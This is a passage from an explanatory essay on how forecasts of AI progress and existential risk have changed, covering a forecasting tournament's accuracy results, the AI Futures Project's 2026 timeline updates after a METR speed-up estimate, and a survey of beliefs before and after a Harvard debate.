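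### Did accuracy vindicate either side?

The Forecasting Research Institute has checked 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, covering AI, climate, weapons and other subjects. The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI. On four tests, including the Olympiad, the experts assigned an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, while the superforecasters assigned 9.7%. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred.

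The experts could be right about how fast AI improves and still be wrong about whether it will kill everyone. If you had thought each group equally likely to understand AI, and treated their forecasts as the predictions of two rival theories, the Olympiad result alone would make you 79% confident in the experts, but only about the speed of AI progress. The four tests also largely measure the same thing, so they don't count as four independent pieces of evidence.

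Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The institute also found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on these near-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

This comparison uses risk estimates from 2022, so it can't show whether anyone has changed their mind since. The 2023 collaboration asked whether superforecasters will raise their estimates to 5% or more, which would show a change, but the answer isn't due until 2030. The sceptics gave such a rise a 5% chance. The answers to the tournament's next batch of questions are also due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

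### A large change in timelines

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, publishes its forecasts regularly, so its changes of mind are unusually easy to follow. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that figure to about 75%. In the spring, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that its authors' dates had hardly moved.

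In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

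The main reason was a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this amounts to a 1.7-times speed-up from AI alone. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, which were the most aggressive, their own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

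The project's researchers had never labelled this a crux, but it worked like one. They had published a probability for a measurable quantity, the measurement surprised them, and they changed their conclusion within weeks. Their model connected the speed-up to the date, so they couldn't easily treat the new figure as irrelevant.

The measurement is rough, though. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If 80% of the acceleration (on a logarithmic scale) comes from AI, that range implies a speed-up from AI of 1.2 to 2.4 times, and the lower figure would have been much less surprising. Simpler extrapolations in the same update give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and they say the modelling may contain errors, though probably none that would overturn the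 main conclusion.

All of this is about when AI will become powerful. The authors also argue that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and they call for a pause. But their new forecasts are dates, and an earlier date doesn't by itself show how much more likely a catastrophe has become. Someone might think the risk is 30% if such an AI arrives before 2028 and 20% if it arrives later. If they then raised the probability of the early date from 50% to 90%, their overall risk estimate would rise only from 25% to 29%. The same news would raise the estimate much more for someone who thinks AI would be safe if it arrived slowly and fatal if it arrived fast.

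The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration might be more like the second person, since their median date for AI taking over from humans was centuries away. The AI Futures Project's current beliefs don't show whether those sceptics would accept METR's figures, or what they would conclude if they did.

### An evening of debate

At a public event at Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, summarised the case that superhuman AI would cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. The event took about an hour. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) provides direct evidence about estimates of risk by comparing anonymous answers from 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

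The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies could proceed largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved up one range, from around 50% to around 70%. This overstates the change, because the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 kept the same answer.

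| How much they had heard about the subject | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

An hour of discussion moved newcomers by 12 points, while eight weeks of argument had barely moved the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration. You would expect something like this from Lewis's many-reasons objection, since a newcomer may have only one or two reasons for an estimate. The expert row covers too few people to support much of a conclusion, since "20%" is two people.

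People may also have changed their answers because they felt some pressure to agree with Soares, whom they had just heard speak, and newcomers may have felt it most. The study had no comparison group, and its second survey came straight after the event, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted. Soares was both the main speaker and a co-author of the study. The audience was also unusual, since its median estimate before the talk was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023.

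Kestin and Soares note that people who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident, and take this as a sign that they were genuinely updating their beliefs. But successful rhetoric could also make people more confident. To tell the two apart, the survey would have had to ask which claim changed people's minds. One plausible crux, which Kestin had raised, was whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. According to the study, this may have reassured the two experts, but nobody asked them whether it did.
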